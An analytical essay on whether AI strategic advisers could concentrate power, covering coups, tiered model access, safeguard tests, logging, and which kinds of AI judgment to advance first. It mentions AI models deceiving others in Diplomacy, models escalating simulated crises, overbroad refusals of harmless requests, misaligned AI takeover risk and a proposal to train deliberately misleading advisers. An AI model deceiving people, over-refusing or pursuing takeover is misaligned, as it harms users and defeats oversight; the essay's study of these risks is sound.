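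The danger depends on how long only a few people have the best adviser. Suppose a group owns 5% of a country's wealth, and its adviser makes that wealth grow by 50% a year while everyone else's grows by 10%. If rivals catch up after three months, the group ends up with 5.4%. If they catch up after two years, it has about 9%. It would need a lead of more than nine years to own half. A lead of a few months, like those among American AI companies today, would therefore add little to the group's share of wealth, even with that very generous growth rate. A short lead would matter more if each round of reinvestment widened it, or if the group used it to win something permanent, such as control over how the country runs its elections.

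Exclusive forecasting tools don't seem to offer such a lead yet, since the winner of September's Metaculus Cup cost so little to build. That may change once AI builds the tools, as Forethought expects. Tracking misinformation, for example, now takes editorial judgment and expert knowledge, which responsible organisations tend to have more of. If AI supplied these, organisations would need computing power instead, which irresponsible ones can buy just as easily.

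### What strategy buys in games and in politics

In games with clear rules, a better strategist wins almost every time. Chess ratings predict results with a formula in which a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

per game, counting a draw as half. Rating lists put the best programs very roughly 800 points above the best people, although the two scales aren't strictly comparable. A gap of 800 points gives an expected score of 99%.

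Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, is closer to politics. Meta's researchers reported in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) that their system, Cicero, averaged 25.8% of the available score over 40 games in an anonymous online league, more than double its human opponents' 12.4%. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues studied about two dozen more games between Cicero and people. Cicero still consistently outplayed them, but it had trouble with deception and persuasion. It seems to have won mainly by choosing better moves rather than by persuading people.

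Newer language models may be better at negotiating. Alex Duffy's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 did best, largely by deceiving the other players. But those players were also language models, which may be easier to fool than people. Payne's nuclear crisis games, where models deceived each other freely, have the same limitation.

Skill is worth less in politics than in Diplomacy, partly because luck matters more. If luck made a rating gap count for a tenth as much, the chess formula would give someone with the same 800-point advantage a 61% chance of winning instead of 99%. That edge is still valuable over many small contests, since someone who wins 61% of the time has roughly an 85% chance of winning most of 21. But a coup is usually a single contest, and the losers can go to prison. Powell and Thyne counted coup attempts around the world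 in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) and found that about half succeeded, even though the plotters were often insiders who presumably thought their odds were good.

Another difference is that every army in Diplomacy is visible on the board, while a plotter has to guess whether a colonel will obey. Better reasoning can improve that guess, but it can't supply facts that nobody has recorded.

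Diplomacy players also start nearly equal, with three or four units each out of 22. Power in politics is much less equal. A brilliant adviser might help a student win a seat on the city council, but a president with the same adviser already commands soldiers and police. Good strategy seems to multiply the power people already have, so the main worry is people who have a lot of it, including the heads of AI companies.

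People also have to accept the result. In February 1981, armed police seized the Spanish parliament, and a general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. Early the next morning, King Juan Carlos said on television that he opposed the coup, and by midday it was over. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers in a coup mostly try to join the side they expect to win, so plotters have to make success look certain. An AI adviser could have written the plotters a better broadcast, but it couldn't have given them the king's authority.

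The effect of persuasion faded in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, but this may understate its importance in a coup, because a plotter needs people to believe something for only one night. Hadshar notes in *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* that control of information has played a significant role in past coups and in democracies that slid towards autocracy.

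### Who had the strongest systems in 2026

Developers always have a model before their customers do, and sometimes customers never get it. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, for example. Companies now also give their strongest systems to vetted customers before any general release.

*Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that in early April about 50 organisations had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which they used to search their own software for weaknesses. In October, Anthropic reorganised this access into three tiers. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the least restricted tier is for a small group of organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight controls. According to CNA, Anthropic and the US government vet these organisations together.

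Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google similarly gave its model first to selected cybersecurity partners, who are not allowed to resell or share their access. Google opened it to paying customers two weeks later, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Axios reported in September that OpenAI would limit GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

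| Model | Who gets the fullest version | What other people get |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Organisations that Anthropic has vetted for cybersecurity or biomedical work | Claude Fable 5.2, the same model with blocks on risky hacking tasks and most biology research |
| GPT-6 Astra | A small group of testers | A version that refuses advanced hacking requests |
| Gemini 4 Argon | At first, testers, trusted partners and government users | Access for paying customers after two weeks, and none for free users |

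The companies set these limits mainly because of cyber and biological risks, not strategic advice. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Fable's extra safeguards let the company offer it to everyone. The exception is AI research, where a similar limit kept Kirgis and colleagues from testing Anthropic's strongest model. If a company's own staff use a model without such a limit, they have an advantage in building the next adviser.

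The safeguards against hacking work as intended. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated cyber operations, five times each. With no special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the lowest tier of access, they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. With the middle tier, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

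Tiers like these would be much harder to build for strategic advice. A request to attack a computer usually looks like one, but a question about how to win over a hostile senate looks the same whether it comes from a reformer or from someone planning to abolish the senate.

The public therefore already has cheap access to much of the strategic skill that companies sell. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is often a word or part of one). At those prices, a 20,000-token plan based on 100,000 tokens of background costs $1.60. Rich users can buy many more plans. Ten thousand a day, covering many rivals and their possible replies, would cost $16,000 a day, or nearly $6 million a year.

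### Everyone, or a few?

If everyone can use the best adviser, reckless people can too, and some may use it well enough to do great harm. If only a few can use it, they may become too powerful to stop. Suppose 10,000 groups have an adviser, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe with it. The total risk is about 10% a year. Suppose instead only ten groups have it, and each has a 1% chance per year of using it to seize lasting control. The total risk is again about 10% a year.

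Giving other people the same tool reduces some of these risks more than others. If a group wants to release a pathogen, its neighbours are not much safer for knowing how to make one too. But if a group wants to take over a country, opponents with an equally good adviser can spot the plan and resist it. If equal access cut each group's chance of seizing control from 1% to 0.1%, the second total would fall to about 1%. The case for wide access is therefore stronger for strategic advice than for biology or hacking, where the companies have been right to be more careful.

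This argument has limits. Strategic advice can also help the group with the pathogen avoid the police. Opponents may not use the adviser or act on its advice. Equal access also does little to stop a race.

### Options in between

Most of the middle options are meant either to give good advice to the people whose job is to check power or to make powerful users easier to monitor.

Developers can already release a model's general judgment to the public while blocking most of its help with hacking and biology, as the split between Fable and Mythos shows. But the blocking can be too broad. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version, with safeguards that Anthropic calls equally robust. If they are, the previous version must have blocked many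 harmless requests.

Hadshar's note gives the best reason to expect that wide access would help. If everyone correctly understands their own interests, it is hard to get a majority of voters or legislators to support concentrating power unless that majority would really gain from it. In the earlier example, voters with a good adviser might notice that the flood law has no end date. But an executive may be so much stronger than everyone else that it can impose its decision, however unpopular. Public advice tools therefore help more against a gradual, legal takeover than against an armed one. Hadshar wrote the note in half an hour as a sketch of the optimistic case, and doesn't try to measure the effect.

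A law could go further and require developers to release a public version of a new model soon after their own staff start using it. That would shorten any period of exclusive access, but it would also pressure developers to release models before they finish testing them. Such a law could have forced OpenAI to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it held back after its own tests.

Davidson and colleagues propose sharing strong AI with several independent parties, so that no small group has it alone. They also want legislatures, as well as the executive, to have technical experts who can oversee AI projects. For strategic advice, this could mean giving courts, legislatures and opposition parties the same adviser as the prime minister. When she proposes the flood law, the opposition could ask the adviser how a government might abuse the law and get an answer before the vote. At the prices above, a national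 parliament could afford even 10,000 long answers a day.

The executive shouldn't control the budget or decide who qualifies for access. Anthropic's top tier has this weakness as a model for political access, because the government helps to vet its members. The institutions would do better to buy from different suppliers, since a single developer could see everyone's questions or tilt everyone's answers. Davidson and colleagues want several suppliers for military AI for a similar reason. Opposition parties can be reckless too, and some would use the adviser to plan their own takeover. Slow purchasing has held back many public agencies, and it could leave a court with a model a year older than the prime minister's.

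Rules built into the AI could replace some of the people who used to refuse to help with a coup. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI not to help with coups, to apply that rule even to their own senior staff, and to audit systems for secret loyalties. In the example of the 50 plotters, if the adviser refuses to plan the coup, the plot again needs the 30 human planners, any of whom might expose it. In *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours considers such audits and better security inside AI companies quite tractable. It is less hopeful about the underlying forces, such as AI replacing workers and feedback loops that leave some groups far more capable than others.

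An AI adviser can easily refuse a general who asks how to arrest the cabinet. Refusing is much harder in the flood example, because an honest prime minister might make each of the same requests. The adviser would have to notice where the requests were leading, which takes the kind of wisdom that Cotton-Barratt wants AI to have. If it were too suspicious, it would refuse to help with ordinary politics, and governments would switch to a model that refused less often.

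Logs of official use would help with this problem, because they let someone look at the steps together. Every question an official put to an AI adviser would go into a sealed record, which a court could open if it had grounds. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme already requires most customers to let it keep data so that it can look for misuse, though some approved organisations may use the programme without their data being kept. Anthropic also plans to let eligible companies store the data on systems they control. Storing its own data may suit a bank, but a prime minister's office could delete its own log, so a court or an independent auditor would need a copy.

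A log of everything a government has asked its AI adviser would be very valuable to a foreign spy, and an official who expects her opponents to read it may stop asking candid questions, such as what could go wrong with her own plan. Keeping the log sealed by default would reduce both problems. An AI auditor could also search it and report only signs of abuse, as long as the prime minister couldn't choose or retrain the auditor. Officials could still use private accounts on their own phones, as they already do with messaging apps, so a logging rule would also need a penalty for doing official business that way.

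## Which kinds of judgment are safest to advance first?

Sealed logs and shared access limit the harm a strong AI adviser can do once it exists. Governments and developers can also influence which kinds of judgment arrive first, and some kinds look much safer than others. William MacAskill made the most direct proposal for influencing that order in a research note that Forethought released in January 2026.

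### MacAskill's proposal

Many plans for managing AI risk involve an international project that would control all AI training above a set computing threshold. MacAskill objects that this would block AI that could help people handle the risks as well as AI that causes them. He would limit the project's monopoly to training that exceeds the threshold and aims at especially dangerous abilities. These are automating machine-learning research or chip design, and producing other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens.

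AI research worries him most because he thinks the other dangers largely follow from it. Once AI automates AI research, easily controlled systems could quickly give way to superintelligence, and a small lead could become decisive.

He wants governments to encourage a group of capabilities that he calls "artificial wisdom":

- forecasting, including forecasts of what AI will soon be able to do
- policy analysis, which shows what options a government has and what each would probably lead to
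- ethical deliberation, for example about digital minds, or about what a large population wants
- help with finding trades and treaties that both sides would prefer
- fast teaching for decision-makers who have to follow a rapidly changing world

Governments could offer grants and prizes, or promise in advance to buy access to any AI that reaches a set score on a test. MacAskill would like AI to far surpass humans in these fields, as it already does in chess and Go, before more general or dangerous systems exist.

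He expects human decision-makers with such tools to keep up with AI progress for longer. He also expects companies to resist this approach less than a blanket ban, because they could still do advanced research and sell the results. Countries outside the project would get useful AI without building their own, so they would have less reason to race. A government can also benefit when its rival has some of these tools. If American and Chinese officials both have an AI that finds treaties both sides would prefer, they are more likely to agree on one.

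MacAskill acknowledges that the rules might miss a dangerous ability, or that somebody might train a permitted model further into a forbidden one. He thinks it could well be worth accepting a little more danger from harmful capabilities to gain the benefits of helpful ones, but he doesn't estimate the added danger or the benefits. In his summary for Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), he is also uncertain whether the approach is technically feasible.

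A reader of the note replied that it would be hard to draw a clear line around AI that can do AI research. MacAskill had already partly answered this. He argued that laws against financial fraud work even though nobody can list every form of fraud, and that only a handful of companies can afford training on this scale, so inspectors could audit models during training or work inside the companies. A government could require companies to get permission for large training runs, or it could let them train freely but make it illegal to produce a model that greatly increases the automation of AI research. He considers the permission rule more restrictive but less risky.

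The line has become harder to draw since then. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all named autonomous AI improvement as a risk in their safety policies. Google DeepMind's wording covered models "capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress", which could include a good coding assistant. By August 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading about a quarter of its AI research work. A strict line would therefore forbid models that companies already sell, which weakens MacAskill's argument that they could make large profits without crossing it. A company can instead keep the ability in the model but block customers from using it, as Anthropic did when it limited its strongest model's help with advanced AI research. But the company's own staff, whose research MacAskill most wants to slow,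 may still have the unrestricted version.

### Arriving before the danger

A safe and useful tool does little good if it comes too late. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, argue that a speed-up of a few months can matter a lot during rapid AI progress, because a remedy may then arrive before the danger instead of after it. They don't expect anyone to bring an important application forward by decades, since companies build most valuable tools soon after they become possible. But they think a push could bring less profitable or harder-to-imagine tools forward by many months or even years.

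An AI inspector that could verify limits on AI training would help address the danger of AI that can hide a secret training run from human inspectors. If the inspector were equally likely to arrive at any time from 6 months before that danger to 18 months after it, it would have a 25% chance of arriving first. Speeding up its development by four months would raise that chance to 42%.

Governments would also need time to adopt the inspector. If that takes six months, the inspector is never ready in time without the push, and is ready 17% of the time with it. Cutting the adoption time from six months to two would help as much as building the inspector four months sooner. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accordingly recommend preparing institutions to use such tools, as well as gathering training data and building tests of quality. For example, they suggest collecting known mistakes in decision-making,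 which developers could use to train AI that helps people avoid large errors.

Advancing a protective kind of judgment helps less if the same work also speeds up the danger it guards against. If work that brought an AI inspector forward by four months also brought forward AI's skill at hiding things from it by four months, the inspector would be no more likely to come first, and everyone would have four months less to prepare for other problems. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) treats negotiation tools as a fairly safe case. Building them could speed up AI by attracting investment or slow it down by drawing talented people away from core AI research, and the net effect is probably very small. Tools that automate research in one field could help automate it in others, so their benefit has to outweigh the lost preparation time.

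Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also warn that a tool for making firm commitments can do harm. Groups could race to extort their opponents with believable threats, and humanity could bind itself to permanent choices before it is wise enough to make them.

### Work that commercial progress won't overtake

An early start achieves little if a company does the same work better a year later. To avoid this, Lukas Finnveden recommends in a 2024 article for Forethought that researchers work on methods that improve with more computing power, because general methods with more computing power have usually beaten methods that build in human knowledge. He also recommends avoiding problems that companies already have huge incentives to solve, such as making AI agents work for longer.

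By the first rule, a forecasting program that follows fixed steps written by experts is a poor investment, because a later model will probably choose its own steps. A system in which AI writes forecasting questions, answers them and checks the outcomes is a better investment, because more computing power produces more training data.

Finnveden's rule about incentives now applies to short-range forecasting. The Hindustan Times reports that a developer behind the startup Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Traders now have plenty of reason to improve such forecasts without help from charities.

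Finnveden expects each range of forecasting to need different methods:

- **Days ahead.** AI can generate and score huge numbers of questions about tomorrow's news, so a model can learn habits that nobody could put into words.
- **One to twelve months ahead.** There are too few results for that. Developers could instead tell different copies of a model to reason in different ways, see which ways work, and teach those to later models.
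- **More than a year ahead.** Nobody has outcomes to train on, so people must judge the reasoning. They could use forecasts over a few months as a laboratory for learning which arguments deserve trust.

For the longest-range forecasts, he wants lessons that people can understand, such as how well arguments from analogy tend to work. If a 100,000-word prompt scores well for unknown reasons, people can't tell whether it will keep working over ten years. He also suggests having a team train AI advisers to mislead people as subtly as possible. If people who rely on those advisers make terrible forecasts, everyone should assume that a misaligned AI could mislead them too.

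These projects are a better use of outside money than short-range forecasting, since few traders will pay for a forecast that nobody can score for ten years. They also need to start early, because testing a model on the past requires training it on data in date order, and a company must choose that method before a large training run begins. Sorting old data by date is difficult because a newspaper may update an article after the event and give away the result.

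Finnveden has a broader reason for hoping that developers can advance judgment separately from other capabilities. He distinguishes "understanding", which includes forecasting, policy, strategy and philosophy, from "building", which includes coding, AI research and biology. Builders usually get quicker feedback, use more exact mathematics, work on problems that split into parts, and meet fewer political biases. Methods designed for messy, political questions with slow feedback might therefore help understanding more than building. He tentatively suspects that favoring understanding in this way would make the world safer. But choosing the direction of a long AI research project also involves messy evidence and slow feedback, so the same methods might also improve those choices.

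### Three tools and their misuse

In February 2026, Forethought sketched three tools to help people understand what is happening and what may come next. It thought developers could already build basic versions of the forecasting and planning tools.

In forecasting on demand, a user types an ordinary question, such as how good British AI will be in two years. The system turns it into several precise questions, looks up how often similar things have happened, searches for news and returns probabilities. It also shows how its precise questions might differ from what the user meant, and could flag subjects where its record is weak.

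Startups already sell AI forecasts. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, paid $8 to ask FutureSearch whether the rate of common colds would halve by 2040. It consulted 212 sources in five minutes and gave a 7% chance. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is encouraging, but nobody will know who was right until 2040. Alexander then asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. Alexander's political allies were putting money and effort into such a treaty, and he set the forecasts aside because he thought the question was unlike those the systems were good at. He may be right, but someone who disliked the answer could say the same. A published record of accuracy for each type of question would help show whether such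 an objection is justified.

A minister who planned to cancel an election could misuse an AI forecasting tool by asking how likely the courts and the army would be to resist in each of the next 12 months, then choosing the month when resistance was least likely. Before selling a faulty product, a company could ask how likely a regulator was to discover the fault.

In scenario planning, the user describes a situation and a possible action. Language models play the people and organisations involved, while another model acts as game master and determines what happens after each move. The system runs the scenario hundreds of times, then reports common outcomes and the moments where a small change made a large difference.

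Running a simulation 300 times could help a government think of possibilities it had missed, but the runs are not independent evidence. If the game master wrongly has armies always obey orders, every run will contain the same mistake. A planning tool built on models like those in Payne's crisis games would predict that almost any crisis will go nuclear. Forethought suggests testing such tools on historical events and near-term questions, but admits that neither fully solves the problem.

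The tool's search for decisive moments would also help an aggressor. A government could test a hundred versions of an invasion to find one whose early steps didn't alarm its neighbours' allies. An extremist group could look for the easiest way to turn a protest into a riot.

**Analysis of public sources.** This tool, mentioned earlier in connection with rival governments, would look for the motives behind public statements by comparing each news story with a database about organisations and people. If a company blamed a foreign government for a hack and its competitors suspected an employee, the tool would give each explanation a probability and show the evidence. Forethought worries that the tool could present a plausible theory with too much confidence, and suggests first building a track record on matters where the truth usually comes out, such as how companies behave around their earnings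 reports.

Individuals are the most exposed to misuse here. A security service could compare a journalist's articles with officials' movements to guess who was talking to her, and a blackmailer could search for inspectors with debts. Developers could limit the tool to public institutions and officials' work, which would protect many private people while keeping most of the benefit for voters.

### Six kinds of judgment compared

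The table rates kinds of judgment that developers could advance. Ratings marked E rest mainly on experiments or measured results, and those marked A rest mainly on argument.

| | Help to human decisions | Use to a misaligned AI | Effect on AI research | Effect between rivals | Can people check quality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Short-range forecasting** | Useful: close to the best professionals, for a few dollars (E) | Some: better timing (A) | Small, unless developers use it to choose experiments (A) | Mixed: can settle a dispute or show the best moment to attack (A) | Yes, within weeks or months (E) |
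| **Policy analysis** | Potentially large, if leaders can and will act on it (A) | Moderate: reveals gaps in the rules (A) | Small if it uses existing models (A) | Mostly good: a rival can copy a sensible rule (A) | Partly: assumptions and early effects (A) |
| **Negotiation help** | Large where some deal suits both sides (A) | High: AI already out-persuades skilled people (E) | Very small (A) | Good if each side can verify the terms, but it also helps collusion (A) | Partly: each side knows whether it likes the terms (A) |
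| **Ethical deliberation** | Potentially very large, for rare permanent choices (A) | Some: persuasive arguments for giving AI power (A) | Very small (A) | Small (A) | Poorly: people struggle to tell true claims from false ones (E) |
| **Long-horizon autonomous planning** | Modest: it carries out choices more than it improves them (A) | Very high: a takeover depends on it (A) | High: agents now fail at steering long projects (E) | Bad: models acting as leaders escalated simulated crises (E) | Poorly: METR's measurements become unreliable above 16 hours (E) |
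| **Research taste** | Small outside research (A) | High: helps it improve itself (A) | High: makes every experiment worth more (A) | Bad: can widen a small lead (A) | Often in capabilities research, less in safety research (E) |

Only eight of the 30 ratings are based mainly on evidence, and some of that evidence is thin. The rating for long projects is based on two research projects, and the one for crises is based on simulations.

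The evidence is best for short-range forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of the ten best, so performance depends on which system a user chooses.

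Short-range forecasting rates safest, but commercial competition is already advancing it. Long-horizon planning and research taste rate most dangerous, and companies have strong reasons to advance those too. Policy analysis is probably the best first target for outside funding. It could help with large decisions, experts can check its assumptions, and it would help a misaligned AI less than negotiation skill or long-term planning would. Forecasting over several months to a few years is a close second, provided researchers publish how well it works.

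Ethical deliberation is harder to rank. It could prevent permanent mistakes, but people might adopt a persuasive system before anyone knows whether its answers are good. Funding would do more good at first if it went to experiments on which kinds of argument lead people to the truth, so that people have a way to judge such a system when it arrives.

The ratings in the column on human decisions depend heavily on how much harm comes from ignorance. Finnveden thinks most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors", because nearly all powerful people want to avoid a takeover but many underestimate the chance of one. He says his estimate of the risk would fall by more than half if people held well-calibrated beliefs about it. Someone who thinks leaders mostly understand the danger and race anyway would rate policy analysis and forecasting lower in that column and negotiation help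 higher, because negotiation might change the incentives.

### How much the form of a tool matters

Developers can build the same skill into very different products, and some of the ratings change a lot as a result.

Long-horizon planning would be safer if AI only proposed plans and people carried them out, because each step would give somebody a chance to refuse. Similarly, an AI that suggests terms for two governments to sign is much safer than one that can bind them, especially given the worry about threats. Limiting AI to advice would barely make research taste safer, because an AI that only ranks ten proposed experiments still speeds up AI research, whether people or machines run them.

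The choice between public and private access mostly affects the column on rivals. Some startups trade on their own forecasts, and their advantage lasts only while other traders don't have the same ones. A government has a similar reason to keep a military forecast secret, and when it does, even a good forecast can create a disagreement that leads to war. Finnveden adds to the case for shared access, as he thinks it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful tools at about the same time.

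Giving everyone the same model may not give them equal advice, though, if rich users can pay for more computing power per question. In a November 2026 Forethought essay, James Tillman argues that some AI systems now keep improving when users use far more computing power on a task than developers used on any similar task in training. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, simulated 1,600 continuations per move in training but played better when it could simulate far more.

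Tillman expects the gains to be largest where a system can easily recognise small improvements, as in mathematics and hacking. For now, that should limit the advantage billionaires can buy in strategic planning. But he expects the gains to spread to other fields as AI learns to notice fine differences in quality, which is itself a form of judgment. Teaching AI to tell a good plan from a slightly better one could therefore increase rich users' advantage in politics. It could also let AI companies turn more computing power into research progress.

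An AI that is good at policy would probably be less narrow than MacAskill's comparison with chess suggests. A Go program knows only Go, but a policy adviser needs to know about medicine, weapons and computers, and the leading AI forecasting systems use the same general language models that write code and answer emails. Developers can still make the product narrower than the model inside it. For example, a forecasting service might accept only questions about future events and return only probabilities and reasons. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also point out that training a model to score well on one task may improve it at others, and recommend that developers choose tests where this happens less.

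The narrow product protects people only while the developer alone has access to the underlying model. If the developer publishes the model, a customer could train it further on AI research, which is the second risk MacAskill admits. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, customers can't adapt it as easily, but they depend more on the developer, which is another reason to buy from several developers. For policy analysis, a government could also pay for good data, clear explanations and tests that work with any model, so that it keeps most of its investment if it changes supplier.
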